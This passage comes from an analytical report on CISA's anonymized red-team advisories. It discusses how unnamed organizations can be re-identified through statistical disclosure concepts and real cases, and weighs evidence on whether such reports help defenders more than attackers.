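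The reports are more reliable as a list of things to check than as a measure of how common each weakness is. A defender can decide to look for default passwords without knowing whether they are a problem at 40% or 90% of organizations, because testers keep finding them at many organizations in several sectors and checking takes little effort. For the same reason, the problems of selection and mix don't weaken CISA's main recommendations for 2023: strong passwords, phishing-resistant MFA, tighter control of privileged accounts, and monitoring for unusual logins.

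### Ten weaknesses without percentages

CISA can leave out percentages when its advice does not depend on them. In October 2023, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which helps protect military networks, published a list of ten common misconfigurations (AA23-278A) without giving a rate for any of them. The list draws on the experience of both agencies' red teams and their blue teams, which work on the defenders' side. It includes default settings, poor separation of ordinary and administrator accounts, weak monitoring inside the network, missing updates, badly configured MFA, and careless handling of passwords.

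The list closely matches the case advisories. Default passwords let the red team into an application at Organization A in 2026, weak monitoring explains much of the 2023 case, and passwords in readable files helped the team in November 2024. This is some evidence that the cases were not outliers, but it is not independent, since CISA's teams contributed to both the list and the advisories.

Leaving out the numbers prevents journalists from turning a theme into a false statistic. It also lets the agencies combine tests that differ too much to count together, such as a three-month red team assessment and a two-week RVA. Financial regulators publish themes from tests of banks in a similar form. But without numbers, nobody can check whether the listed weaknesses are common. The agencies' teams decided what belonged on the list, and a reader cannot tell whether the tenth item is nearly as widespread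 as the first or much rarer. A second list published some years later would not show whether a weakness had become less frequent unless it dropped off the list.

For a defender deciding where to start, the list of themes is probably as useful as the charts and quicker to read. Judging whether a sector is getting safer requires better numbers than CISA has published. Reporting how many organizations had each weakness, alongside how many were tested, would already be a large improvement.

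### After fiscal year 2023

It is unclear whether the series has continued. In July 2025, the newest analysis on CISA's web page covered fiscal year 2023 and had been published in September 2024. The lack of a newer one doesn't show that the series had ended, because the 2023 analysis also took almost a year to appear. CISA may have published analyses for 2024 and 2025 since then.

The CISA Vulnerability Review, released in 2026, covers fiscal years 2024 and 2025, but its subject is software flaws. It deals with the root causes of insecure software and the flaws that real attackers exploit, according to the announcement reproduced in *Recent Cybersecurity Alerts/Updates*, a page from NASCUS, an association of state credit union regulators. CISA found that many attackers scan for simple, known flaws, and that they most reliably get in through programs that fail to check their input or mishandle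 memory. CISA also blames slow updating and products that their makers no longer support. It describes the review as a baseline, taken before the use of AI to find flaws becomes more widespread.

The Vulnerability Review therefore cannot extend the RVA figures by two years. Software flaws differ from weaknesses such as a password left in a shared folder, which can remain even after an organization has installed every update. The announcement does not mention RVAs.

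CISA's capacity to test is also under strain. The agency has lost staff and contracts since early 2025, and it is giving up some of its services. Geller (2026), in *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators*, reported on September 1, 2026 that workload concerns had prompted the decision. The agency's total losses do not show how many testers still run RVAs. But if CISA runs fewer tests, each organization will count for more in any future totals, and a change in the mix of organizations will change those totals more.

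## How an unnamed organization can be identified

A report that omits an organization's name still contains facts about it, and some readers can identify the organization by combining those facts with what they already know. A competitor, a supplier or a former employee can recognize it at once, even if most of the public cannot.

*k-Anonymity* (Sweeney, 2002), a computer science paper on releasing personal data safely, gives a well-known demonstration of how medical records can be traced to a person. A Massachusetts agency that bought health insurance for state employees had given researchers, and sold to industry, records on about 135,000 employees and their relatives, believing the data was anonymous. For twenty dollars, Sweeney bought the Cambridge voter list, which included names, birth dates, sex and ZIP codes. Governor William Weld lived in Cambridge. Six voters had his birth date,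 three of them were men, and he was the only one of the three in his ZIP code. The medical data also included birth date, sex and ZIP code, so Sweeney could identify Weld's records. Sweeney had earlier estimated from census data that 87% of Americans were probably unique in their combination of these three facts.

Like a person's birth date, an organization's sector, size and region can be identifying details, which are facts that help a reader narrow down the possibilities without naming the organization. Sweeney calls a set of such facts a quasi-identifier, a term she credits to T. Dalenius. The voter list is an example of outside knowledge, which is anything a reader already knows or can look up and combine with the report.

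### Counting the candidates

The anonymity set is the group of organizations that a reader cannot rule out. As a hypothetical example, suppose a report describes one of 3,000 organizations and contains four identifying details.

| Detail in the report | Share of organizations it fits | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|
| None | All | 3,000 |
| Sector | 1 in 10 | 300 |
| Number of sites | 1 in 5 | 60 |
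| Region | 1 in 10 | 6 |
| An unusual product, which most organizations do not have | 1 in 3 | 2 |

The sector alone still leaves 300 candidates, which sounds safe, but the four details together leave two.

The calculation multiplies the shares: 3,000 × 1/10 × 1/5 × 1/10 × 1/3 = 2. This assumes that the details are independent, so that the product, for example, is equally common in organizations of every sector, region and size. Real details are often related. If a local supplier had sold the product to every candidate in the region, the last detail would rule out nobody and six would remain. If organizations in that sector hardly ever bought it, the tested organization might be the only one left. Multiplication can therefore make a report look either safer or riskier than it is. A careful publisher would instead count how many organizations on a real list fit all the details.

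Even if exactly two organizations fit the description, the tested one may be easier to identify than by a one-in-two guess. Staff at the other organization can identify it with certainty if they know that CISA did not test them. Other readers may think one of the two is more likely, for instance because its annual report mentioned a government security exercise.

Sweeney turned this kind of counting into a standard called k-anonymity. A table meets it if every combination of identifying details belongs to at least k records. If k is 5, a reader who knows a patient's birth year, sex and area will find at least five matching records, and cannot tell from those details which is the patient's. A publisher can raise k by making details vaguer, for example by giving the birth year instead of the full birth date or removing the last digit of the ZIP code.

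A case advisory contains only one or two records, so the standard does not fit it directly. A related standard that Sweeney calls k-map fits better. It requires the released details to match at least k organizations in the outside world. Sweeney warns that this can be extremely difficult for a publisher to check, because it depends on what other sources contain. The outside world also contains many more organizations than CISA's customer list, but this helps CISA only as long as readers do not have the list. If the list leaked, the anonymity set of every advisory would shrink, even though the list contained no findings.

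Later publications can also make identification possible. Sweeney gives an example of two tables made from the same medical records. In each, every patient shares their identifying details with at least one other. But the tables leave different details vague, so a reader who matches them by the patients' medical problems can fill in the gaps and single out some patients. Sweeney's remedy is to treat everything in an earlier release as a possible identifying detail when preparing the next one.

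For a red-team advisory, the later publication might be a trade association's notice, a conference talk or a utility's request for money to replace an old server. CISA controls none of these. Ordinary details in the advisory can also narrow the set of possible organizations more than they seem to. The water utility in the 2026 advisory had a security operations center, which most small utilities do not. A reader who knows this can rule out a large share of the country's water utilities, even though CISA did not give the utility's size.

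### When all the candidates share the finding

A reader may learn something about a particular organization without finding out which result belongs to it. *ℓ-Diversity* (Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues) gives the example of an invented hospital that publishes a table in which every patient matches at least three others. Alice knows that her neighbor Bob is a patient there, and she knows his age and where he lives. Four records fit him, and all four patients have cancer, so Alice learns his diagnosis without knowing which record is his.

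Groups whose members all share the same sensitive fact need not be rare. Machanavajjhala and colleagues imagine 60,000 records in groups of five, with three possible diagnoses. If the diagnoses are equally common and unrelated to the identifying details, the chance that a whole group shares one diagnosis is 3 × (1/3)⁵, or 1 in 81. About 148 of the 12,000 groups would therefore reveal every member's diagnosis, exposing some 740 people in total. As a remedy, they propose ℓ-diversity, which requires the sensitive facts in each group to vary. Roughly speaking, if ℓ is 3, every group must contain at least three well-represented diagnoses.

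CISA's yearly reports nearly have this problem when almost all the organizations in a group share a weakness. The Coast Guard found default passwords at 94.4% of the organizations it assessed for the 2023 report, so anyone who knows that it assessed a certain port can be fairly sure that the port had them. A case advisory does not have this effect, because CISA did not test most of the organizations in its anonymity set, and findings that are true of one candidate may be false of all the others.

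An organization in the tested group can also use its own result to infer the others' results. sdcTools' *Frequency tables*, a chapter of a European handbook for statistical agencies, gives the example of six divorced people in an area, five of whom work full time and one part time. The part-time worker can infer that the other five work full time. In the same way, if a report stated that five out of six utilities had missed the testers, the utility that caught them would know that the other five had failed. If it also knew which utilities took part, it could name the five that failed.

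Variety within the group does not always protect its members, because a reader may know enough to rule out some of the possibilities. In another of Machanavajjhala and colleagues' examples, the records that match a Japanese patient show either heart disease or a viral infection. Alice knows that heart disease is very uncommon among Japanese people and concludes that the patient has the infection. A security report could expose a hospital in the same way. Suppose that testers got into half of a group of hospitals through a cloud service and the other half through an old web server. A supplier who knows that one of the hospitals does not use the cloud can tell that the testers got in through its web server.

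### Rules for business statistics

Statistical agencies often publish totals for industries with only a few companies, and they use fixed rules to decide which totals are safe to release. sdcTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, a chapter of the *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (2025), assumes that a company's competitors and others who know the industry well are the most likely to try to uncover its figures.

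The simplest rule is a minimum number of contributors, usually three. If a region has one mining company, the region's mining turnover is that company's turnover. If it has two, each can subtract its own figure from the total to get the other's. With three, a company that subtracts its own figure gets only the sum of the other two. The same arithmetic applies to security findings. If CISA reported that two hospitals had 70 administrator accounts without MFA, a hospital that knew 20 were its own would know that the other had 50.

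A minimum of three contributors does not guarantee that a company's figure stays secret, because several companies could pool their figures, or one financial adviser could work for all but one of them. The handbook nevertheless says that a higher minimum has little point in most cases, because the agency cannot know how many figures an outsider already has. In its example, 99 of 100 companies must publish their figures because they are on the stock market. Anyone could subtract those figures from the total to find the last company's. To guard against this everywhere, an agency would have to withhold every total with fewer than 101 contributors.

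Having many contributors gives little protection if one accounts for most of the total. In another of the handbook's examples, a region has 51 mining companies, one of which has 99% of the turnover, so the regional total is a very good estimate of that company's turnover. A dominance rule is meant to prevent this by treating a total as unsafe if the n largest contributors together account for more than k percent of it, with n and k chosen by the agency.

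A dominance rule based only on the largest contributor's share can allow publication of a total from which the second largest contributor can closely estimate the largest's figure. The handbook gives the example of a total of 100,000, to which the largest company contributes 50,000 and the next 49,000. A rule that allows one company to contribute up to 90% would permit publication of this total. The second company could then subtract its own 49,000 and learn that the largest company's figure is at most 51,000, which is only 2% above the actual figure.

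The p% rule deals with this directly. Let X be the total, x₁ the largest contribution and x₂ the second largest. The second-largest contributor is in the best position to estimate x₁, because it can subtract the biggest known amount. Its estimate is X − x₂. This is too high by X − x₁ − x₂, which is the sum of everything the smaller companies contributed. The rule treats the total as unsafe if this error is less than p percent of the largest contribution:

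X − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) · x₁

With p set to 10, the error in the example would have to be at least 5,000. It is only 1,000, so the agency must not publish the total. If the second company had contributed 30,000 and smaller companies the remaining 20,000, its estimate would have been 70,000, which is 40% too high, and the agency could have published the total.

Agencies may announce which rule they use but should keep the value of p secret. *Methods for Tabular Data*, a chapter of the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Report on Statistical Disclosure Limitation Methodology* (2005), shows why. In its example, an agency withholds a total of 100, and a reader works out from the rest of the table that the total lies between 80 and 120. A reader who also knows that p is 20, meaning that the agency protects totals to within 20% either way, can infer that the total is exactly 100, because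 no other number fits. The committee has since replaced the report with an online toolkit, but the European handbook of 2025 still uses the same p% formula.

Withholding one number is often not enough to hide it. The European handbook describes an economic sector with a total production of 56,600 million euros and three subsectors. The agency has published the figures for two of them, 47,600 and 8,002, so a reader can subtract to find the third, 998. The agency therefore has to withhold either a second, harmless figure or the total as well. Comparing two overlapping tables can expose a small group in the same way. For instance, CISA's texts on fiscal year 2023 give 143 assessments in one place and 145 in another. If CISA had published complete counts for each group, and the smaller group lay within the larger, a reader could have subtracted one set from the other and obtained the results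 of just two organizations.

Agencies can also add random noise to the figures. The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* describes a method from the Australian Bureau of Statistics that keeps the noise consistent between tables, so that comparing them does not expose the true numbers. For business totals, the method scales the noise to the largest contribution, so a total dominated by one company changes much more than one with many similar contributors. For a small group of tested organizations, noise strong enough to protect each of them could easily hide the result readers want.

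These rules can't be applied to security tests without some thought. The *Report on Statistical Disclosure Limitation Methodology* notes that agencies do not generally treat counts of businesses as sensitive, because so much about a business is already public. That reasoning applies to a count of companies that make cement, but not to a count of companies that failed to notice an intruder.

CISA's charts for 2023 include techniques that worked only once, fewer than the usual minimum of three. This probably did little harm, because the charts do not give the organization's sector, size or location. The organization might recognize itself, but many statistical agencies do not consider that alone a risk. The risk would be greater if CISA broke the results down by sector, as a fair comparison between years requires. It would then have to combine small sectors or omit some of their figures, and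 check that readers could not work out the omitted figures by subtraction.

### The agency behind a 2022 advisory

All these methods protect against readers who try to calculate which organization it is, but a reporter can instead ask someone who knows. The real identifications described below seem to have happened this way, though they concern a break-in by hackers and penalties for breaking security rules, not red-team tests.

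On November 16, 2022, CISA and the FBI published advisory AA22-320A about a break-in at a federal civilian agency, which they did not name. CISA worked on the incident from mid-June to mid-July of that year, according to the advisory, *Iranian Government-Sponsored APT Actors Compromise Federal Network, Deploy Crypto Miner, Credential Harvester* (CISA, 2022). The hackers got in through Log4Shell, a widely known software flaw, on a VMware Horizon server that the agency had not updated. They installed a cryptocurrency miner, reached the domain controller and stole credentials.

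The agency remained anonymous for a day, until the Washington Post reported on November 17 that it was the Merit Systems Protection Board, according to CyberScoop. Risky Biz News' *Iranian state hackers* describes the board as a small agency that protects government workers against partisan political actions, and attributes the identification to people familiar with the investigation. SC Magazine's *Iranian compromise of federal network demonstrates enduring nature of Log4j* also attributes it to anonymous sources.

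The identification is credible but not official. CISA's advisory does not name the board, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of U.S. federal agency* (2022), an entry in a public record of state-backed hacking, lists it only as the suspected victim. The details in the advisory could have described many agencies, and making them vaguer would not have stopped someone who had worked on the case from naming the board to a reporter.

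The risk of identification depends on how many people know the organization's name, as well as how many organizations fit the description. Suppose that each of 50 people has a 1% chance of telling a reporter, and that their decisions are independent. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. With 100 people, it is 63%. These figures are invented, and the decisions may not be independent, since one careless meeting could affect many people at once. But the example shows how a small risk per person adds up. By the time CISA publishes a red-team advisory, many more people may know the name than the few who knew about the test while it was secret.

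The case does not show how often names leak, because a case in which the name stays secret gets no news coverage. Reporters may also try harder to find the name after a break-in by Iranian hackers than after a voluntary test, since the break-in is more newsworthy.

### The utilities behind unnamed penalties

Electric grid regulators have a longer history of publishing security failures without names. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a nonprofit, sets and enforces the grid's security rules, called the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has the final say over NERC's penalties. When NERC penalized a company for breaking a CIP standard, it filed a notice with FERC and published a version with the company's name and other passages blacked out.

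These versions still contained useful information. NERC's *Notice of Penalty* (May 2019) refers to the violator only as "the Entity". But it identifies specific requirements that the company broke, including one on assessing the risks posed by personnel, and attributes the violations to inadequate processes and procedures.

On January 25, 2019, NERC filed a notice fining an unnamed company $10 million for 127 violations, a record penalty under the grid-security rules. A week later, Sobczak and Behr (2019) identified the company as Duke Energy, one of the largest American power companies, in *Duke agreed to pay record fine for lax security*. Their article, for the trade publication E&E News, cited multiple industry sources. The Wall Street Journal also identified Duke, according to SecurityWeek. NERC declined to name the company, and Duke would not comment.

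The notice ran to 765 pages, and its details may have helped readers guess the name. NERC wrote of "the Companies" in the plural and of poor communication between parts of the organization at several locations. This suggests a group of utilities with one owner, which would rule out most small power companies. Sobczak and Behr, however, rely on people in the industry for the name and do not report working it out from such clues.

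In the same article, Sobczak and Behr identify Pacific Gas & Electric, a California utility, as the company that received NERC's previous record penalty for security violations, $2.7 million. Their sources confirmed that the utility had left sensitive drawings of the grid exposed on the public internet for ten weeks in 2016, until a friendly hacker warned it.

Regulators had kept Duke's name secret because the company might find more gaps while it overhauled its security. E&E News published the name because its sources said Duke had improved its defenses in recent years. At the end of August, Mabee (2019), a campaigner for disclosure, complained in the blog post *Duke Energy Notice of Penalty Docket Shut Down!* that neither NERC nor the US government had acknowledged that the violator was Duke. The identification is well supported by two news organizations, but like that of the federal agency,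 it rests on unnamed sources.

The law firm Willkie (2019) explained that a violator's name stayed confidential unless someone leaked it or it had to be released under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives the public a right to request government records. A FOIA release had already exposed violations. Meanwhile, the campaign group Public Citizen asked FERC to make NERC name the company behind the record penalty. It announced the filing in *FERC Should Require Naming the Utility Facing a Record Penalty*.

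### How the redacted notices disappeared

By the summer of 2019, the secrecy of these notices had become, in the words of FERC Commissioner LaFleur, an issue of growing controversy (*Statement of Commissioner LaFleur*, 2019). On August 27, FERC and NERC staff published a joint white paper proposing a new format for the notices (FERC, *Notice of White Paper*, 2019). The law firm summary *FERC and NERC Issue Joint White Paper on Notices of Penalty* (Troutman Energy Report, 2019) attributes the proposal to a rise in FOIA requests for nonpublic details such as violators' names. The change would not have been retroactive.

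The staff proposed to name violators and withhold most details. Each notice would have had a public cover letter giving the company's name, the standard it had broken and the size of the penalty, but not the specific requirement. The description of the violation would have stayed confidential.

A second joint white paper dropped this plan in 2020, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC and NERC Staff Reverse Course, Opt for Confidentiality on CIP Violations* (2020). Instead, NERC would ask FERC to treat the filings as Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information, a category of sensitive information about the grid, and FERC's staff would apply that label to each entire filing. NERC would also stop posting the redacted versions.

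| | Redacted notices before the change | 2019 proposal | 2020 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Violator's name** | Withheld | Public | Withheld |
| **Size of penalty** | Public | Public | Withheld with the filing |
| **Rule broken** | Public in part, sometimes down to the requirement | Standard only | Withheld with the filing |
| **Causes and repairs** | Public in part | Withheld | Withheld with the filing |

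The public therefore did not get the names that the 2019 proposal had offered, and also lost the redacted notices it already had. Troutman Energy Report says the postings ended because of the risk of disclosing information about violations. It does not mention the press reports about Duke, so the exposure of one company's name cannot be said to have caused the change. Security staff at other utilities had been able to learn from the notices what went wrong and why without knowing the violator's name.

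## Whether unnamed reports help defenders

CISA publishes red-team results mainly so that defenders elsewhere can learn from them. For a report to do more good than harm in this way, five things have to be true:

- Other organizations have the same weakness.
- Someone there who can do something about it reads the report.
- That person has the time, skill and authority to fix the weakness.
- The organization would not have fixed it anyway.
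- Attackers gain less from the report than defenders do.

The benefit to defenders depends on four fractions multiplied together. Suppose a report could be useful to 1,000 organizations. The weakness exists at 60% of them, the right person reads the report at 10% of those, 30% of these readers fix the problem, and half of the fixes would have happened anyway. The report then makes nine organizations safer (1,000 × 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.5). These figures are invented, but they show how quickly the benefit shrinks. Helping nine organizations may still justify writing the report, which takes little work compared with running the test.

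### The same weaknesses keep turning up

There is good evidence that many organizations share the weaknesses. Default settings, readable passwords and poor monitoring recur in the case advisories, the yearly summaries and the 2023 list of common misconfigurations. When it announced the list, CISA (2023) called the problems "a trend of systemic weaknesses in many large organizations", including some with mature security. According to the NSA, the list also includes information from both agencies' hunt and incident response teams, who deal with real intruders rather than simulated attacks. The agencies' teams have worked on networks across the Defense Department, federal civilian agencies, and state, local, tribal and territorial governments.

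CISA gave defenders much the same advice in 2026 as in 2023. A skeptic can take this as evidence that the earlier reports didn't work, because if they had, testers should be finding fewer of the same failures.

But testers would probably miss a modest improvement. Suppose 60% of organizations leave readable passwords on shared drives, and an advisory persuades one in twenty of them to clean up. The rate falls to 57%. In a random sample of 100 organizations, chance can easily move the result by ten points either way, so nobody would notice a three-point drop. The case advisories cover five organizations, none of which was publicly retested. The recurrence makes it unlikely that the reports transformed security, but they may have had a small effect.

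The skeptic's point is stronger against the assumption that defenders lack information. Organizations that still have a widely known weakness may instead lack money, staff or management support. In the November 2024 case, a known flaw stayed unfixed even after someone had exploited it, and a report about another organization's network is a much weaker prompt to act than that.

### How the advisories reach defenders

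Many defenders probably hear about an advisory from a sector body rather than from CISA. WaterISAC posted a note on the 2026 advisory two days after CISA published it. Its analyst concluded that, for the small, stretched teams common at water utilities, knowing what normal activity looks like and letting defenders act fast matter more than owning many security tools. WaterISAC also warned that catching an intruder quickly in on-site systems does not automatically protect cloud accounts.

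WaterISAC could write this because CISA had disclosed the sector. The November 2024 advisory withheld the sector, and WaterISAC's notice about it only passed on the lessons CISA had drawn for everyone, such as relying less on software that watches individual machines and giving staff more training. None of them was specific to water. Two notices are thin evidence, and a utility's success was newsworthy to WaterISAC anyway. Still, the example shows what an intermediary can add when it knows that a case comes from its members' sector.

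The American Hospital Association also reposted the summary and three urgent recommendations from CISA's February 2023 advisory, adding contact details for an adviser whom member hospitals could call. Companies that sell security tests use the advisories too. AttackIQ's *Response to CISA Advisory (AA24-326A)* (2024), published one day after the November 2024 advisory, recommends ways to imitate the attack on one's own network. AttackIQ was promoting its services, but such material can save defenders work.

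These notices show that the advisories circulate, but not that the right people read them, and none gives a number of readers. Interest in government security programs varies, and the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* notes that some partnership initiatives have drawn little interest.

CISA runs a free feed of machine-readable signs of attack called Automated Indicator Sharing. The number of participants fell from 304 in 2020 to 105 in 2024, according to the Department of Homeland Security inspector general's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025). The auditors asked 135 participants for their views. Ten replied, all of them private organizations, and those the auditors interviewed found the feed useful. Participants who didn't reply and organizations that had left may think otherwise, so praise from the remaining users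 is a poor measure of a program's value. The decline isn't evidence that few people read the advisories, since joining the feed takes an agreement and some technical work, while anyone can open an advisory.

### What the auditors found

No known study measures whether red-team advisories lead other organizations to fix anything. The closest audits cover CISA's other products and government information sharing in general.

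In *Cybersecurity* (2024), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 13 CISA products and services for operational technology. It asked 13 outside organizations about problems with these products and services. Ten described good experiences with the products, which include advisories on flaws in industrial equipment. Some said the advisories had helped users find weaknesses in their own systems. Two complained about the advisories or the accompanying guidance.

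The answers are encouraging, but they come from a small and friendly group. GAO chose the 13 bodies, including equipment makers that had joined a CISA working group and researchers who had contributed to the advisories. CISA could show that it measured customer service for only one of the 13 offerings, its training courses. Officials said they also measured it for several others, including the industrial advisories, but gave the auditors no documents to prove it.

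GAO recommended that CISA measure customer service. The Department of Homeland Security said in January 2025 that CISA now had measures of how well customers can discover, access and use its services. GAO still lists the recommendation as open because the department has not provided evidence of the measures. Even good scores would not prove that the reports help defenders, because readers can like an advisory without acting on it.

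Measuring results is harder than measuring satisfaction. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023) recommended that the White House's cyber office define outcome measures for its plans to improve the sharing of threat information. The office objected that the field had no validated outcome measures and that developing them would probably take years, according to HSToday's *GAO*. But by December 2024, it was working on adding such measures to a later version of its plan.

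The office had a point, because the best result of an advisory is a prevented break-in, and nobody can count those. But outsiders can sometimes count repairs, and researchers have done so for two other kinds of warning: a public list of software flaws and private messages to the owners of vulnerable systems.

### Repairs after a public warning

Most of the failures in the advisories can be fixed without new technology. The red team did not use a zero-day (a flaw unknown to the software's maker) at either organization in the 2026 advisory. As eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) points out, the weaknesses lay in settings, passwords and permissions that security teams can check directly. However, those teams may not have time to check them.

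The best-studied public warning is CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, a list of software flaws that attackers are known to be using. Like an advisory, the catalog is open to everyone and names no victims. Federal agencies must fix each listed flaw by a deadline, but the list is only advice for other organizations. Bitsight's *A Global View of CISA KEV Catalog* (2024) explains that CISA created the catalog partly to help organizations decide which flaws to fix first. Tens of thousands of new flaws appear every year, and CISA cited data showing that attackers were using less than 4% of all known flaws.

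Bitsight, a company that scans organizations' systems from outside, found a median repair time of 174 days for flaws listed in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog and 621 days for unlisted ones, according to The Record's *KEV list vulnerabilities patched significantly faster*. This comparison probably overstates the catalog's effect. CISA lists a flaw only if attackers are exploiting it and a remedy exists, and many organizations would hurry to fix such a flaw without the list. Dark Reading's *Does CISA's KEV Catalog Speed Up Remediation?* reports from the same study that organizations fixed listed critical flaws 2.6 times faster than unlisted ones, but that listing made almost no difference for medium-severity flaws. Part of the overall gap may therefore arise because listed flaws tend to be more serious.

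CISA's estimate of the difference is much smaller. SecurityWeek reported that federal agencies and other organizations enrolled with CISA fixed listed flaws nine days faster on average, or 36 days faster if the flaws could be reached from the internet. The number of listed flaws left open for 45 days or more fell by 72% at federal agencies and by 31% at local governments and infrastructure operators. The two groups differ in more than the deadlines, so the comparison can't isolate the deadlines' effect. But it fits the idea that an obligation to fix flaws achieves something that information alone doesn't, and a red-team advisory imposes no obligation on its readers.

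Acting on an advisory also takes more work than acting on a catalog entry, which usually requires one update. An advisory may require separating networks, changing how alerts are handled or giving analysts more authority. Many organizations already struggle with the updates. VPN Central's *One billion KEV records show patching teams are working harder* describes an analysis of 10,000 organizations by the security company Qualys. The share of critical flaws still open after a week rose from 56% to 63% over four years, although the organizations were dealing with 6.5 times as many flaws as in 2022.

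Government help with the larger changes is scarce. CISA reviews the design of networks with industrial equipment, but GAO found that by May 2023 CISA had carried out only 125 of the 572 reviews requested since 2019, though some applicants were ineligible. The six free assessments that CISA is ending, as Geller reported, covered subjects such as ransomware readiness and incident management. CISA will refer organizations to a set of written security goals instead. Five House Democrats have asked GAO to examine how the agency's staff cuts have affected its work, according to Nextgov's *House Democrats ask GAO to review CISA workforce cuts* (2026).

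### Repairs after a private warning

Controlled trials can separate the effect of a warning from repairs that would have happened anyway. Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues ran one in early 2016 with 44,790 vulnerable websites (*Hey, You Have a Problem*). They randomly divided the sites into five equal groups and sent warnings about four of them, using a different channel for each group. They didn't send warnings about the fifth group until the trial ended. They sent the first warnings on January 14 and reminders two and four weeks later, then counted the repaired sites on February 16.

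Nearly all the sites (43,865) used WordPress, a common program for building websites, and had flaws that were already public and fixed in its latest version. The other 925 were popular sites with flaws that, as far as the researchers knew, nobody had reported to their operators.

| Who received the warning | Sites with public WordPress flaws repaired | Sites with previously unreported flaws repaired |
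|---|---|---|
| General addresses at the site, such as webmaster@ | 25.1% | 13.5% |
| The registered owner of the site's address | 26.5% | 11.4% |
| The company hosting the site | 25.8% | 8.6% |
| National and international response teams | 25.9% | 16.8% |
| Nobody (control group) | 23.3% | 2.2% |

Warnings had a much larger effect when they told people something new. For the public flaws, repair rates in the four warned groups averaged 25.8%, only 2.5 points above the control group, so about nine in ten of the repairs would have happened without a warning, many through routine updates. For the unreported flaws, the average was 12.6%, nearly six times the control group's rate, so the warnings caused most of the repairs.

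Most of the warnings failed because nobody read them. Of the 35,832 reports the researchers sent, only 2,064 (5.8%) reached someone. When the owner of a vulnerable site read a report, about 40% of the sites were repaired, though some would have been repaired anyway.

*You've Got Vulnerability* (Li, Durumeric and colleagues, 2016) describes a similar trial with thousands of network operators, some of whom had left industrial control systems exposed to the internet. Writing directly to the registered contact, with the details in the message, worked best. It led to significantly more repairs than no warning, but most people contacted did nothing, and those who acted often fixed only part of the problem. Repeating the message didn't help.

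Later research has not found an easy remedy. In *Didn't You Hear Me?*, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues followed up with more than 24,000 domains to find out why warnings achieve so little. Reaching the right person remained a problem, and *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) notes that the field still lacks agreed best practices for large-scale warnings. In *Tell Me You Fixed It*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) tested a stronger measure, quarantining vulnerable systems until their owners repaired them. This worked better than messages had in earlier trials.

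All these trials tested private messages about a flaw in the recipient's own system. A red-team advisory describes someone else's system, so readers must first check whether they have the same problem, which probably makes them less likely to act. But people who open an advisory have usually chosen to read about security, while the researchers' emails often went to spam folders or unattended mailboxes. The 40% repair rate among people who read the messages could therefore be too high or too low an estimate for advisories.

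Much of the advice in the advisories is old, which suggests that repeating it adds little, as with the public WordPress flaws. But routine updates don't remove a password from a shared folder or make an analyst look at an alert, so these problems are less likely to go away by themselves. The advisories are most likely to change something where they include details that a checklist leaves out, such as how the alerts at Organization A came to be buried among false alarms.

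### What attackers learn

Disclosing a new software flaw can help attackers almost immediately. On August 17, 2026, GitLab, whose software many companies use to store and manage their code, released a fix for a critical flaw. Researchers saw attempts to exploit it within two days, according to SANS, a security training organization. Attackers knew which flaw to target, and many defenders had not yet installed the fix.

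A red-team advisory gives attackers less, because it mostly describes known techniques, many of which are already in MITRE ATT&CK. A foreign intelligence service that can break into a federal agency doesn't need CISA to explain phishing or password theft. Less skilled attackers may benefit from seeing the techniques in an order that works, and even skilled ones may value knowing what defenders tend to miss. For example, if CISA's red team has never seen an organization limit when programs can sign in to its cloud, an attacker can expect to find that gap almost anywhere.

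Attackers can also use a report faster than defenders can. An attacker can try a method the same day, while organizations take months to fix even flaws that they know criminals are exploiting. Whether a report helps defenders more than attackers therefore depends on how much of it is new to attackers. The advisories published so far probably help defenders more, because most of the methods were already known and accounts of how defenders failed are hard to find elsewhere. No one seems to have studied how attackers use red-team advisories, so this judgment is based on what the advisories contain.

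### What aviation does differently

The strongest precedent for learning from unnamed reports is NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send it confidential accounts of mistakes and near misses. NASA's analysts, who include experienced pilots and controllers, read the reports and can call the sender with questions. They then remove names and other identifying details and add many of the accounts to a public database. They also send alerts about urgent hazards to people who can fix them, and publish a monthly newsletter of lessons.

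The system grew out of an accident that a shared report might have prevented. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what the controller's clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about it.

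This case meets nearly every condition listed at the start of this section, which makes its lesson easier to pass on than most lessons from a computer network. Any crew flying that approach could have made the mistake, pilots routinely read safety notices, and the remedy was simply to stay higher for longer. The TWA crew evidently did not know of the danger, and the warning would not have helped an attacker.

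Crews from different airlines use the same airports, charts and radio phrases, and many fly the same models of aircraft, so correcting a confusing chart helps everyone who uses it. But each organization's network is a different collection of products and settings, so its defenders have to work out how a lesson applies to their own network. The nearest equivalent to a confusing chart is a bad default in widely used software. For example, a Microsoft default let any user add computers to Organization A's domain. Microsoft could change that default for future customers, which would probably protect more organizations than persuading each one to change it.

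NASA also receives far more reports, on the order of 100,000 a year, while CISA has published accounts of five organizations in three and a half years. With thousands of reports, analysts can notice that crews keep misreading the same instruction at one airport, even if each crew thought its own mistake was just a lapse. Readers of five accounts can see a possible pattern, but they can't tell which details matter and which were peculiar to one organization.

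People in aviation also have a reason to report their mistakes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally waives its penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it to NASA within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA runs the system because pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the FAA, which regulates them, and NASA has no power to punish them. An organization that volunteers for a CISA test gets free expertise, but it gets no comparable benefit for telling others about a failure it found itself.

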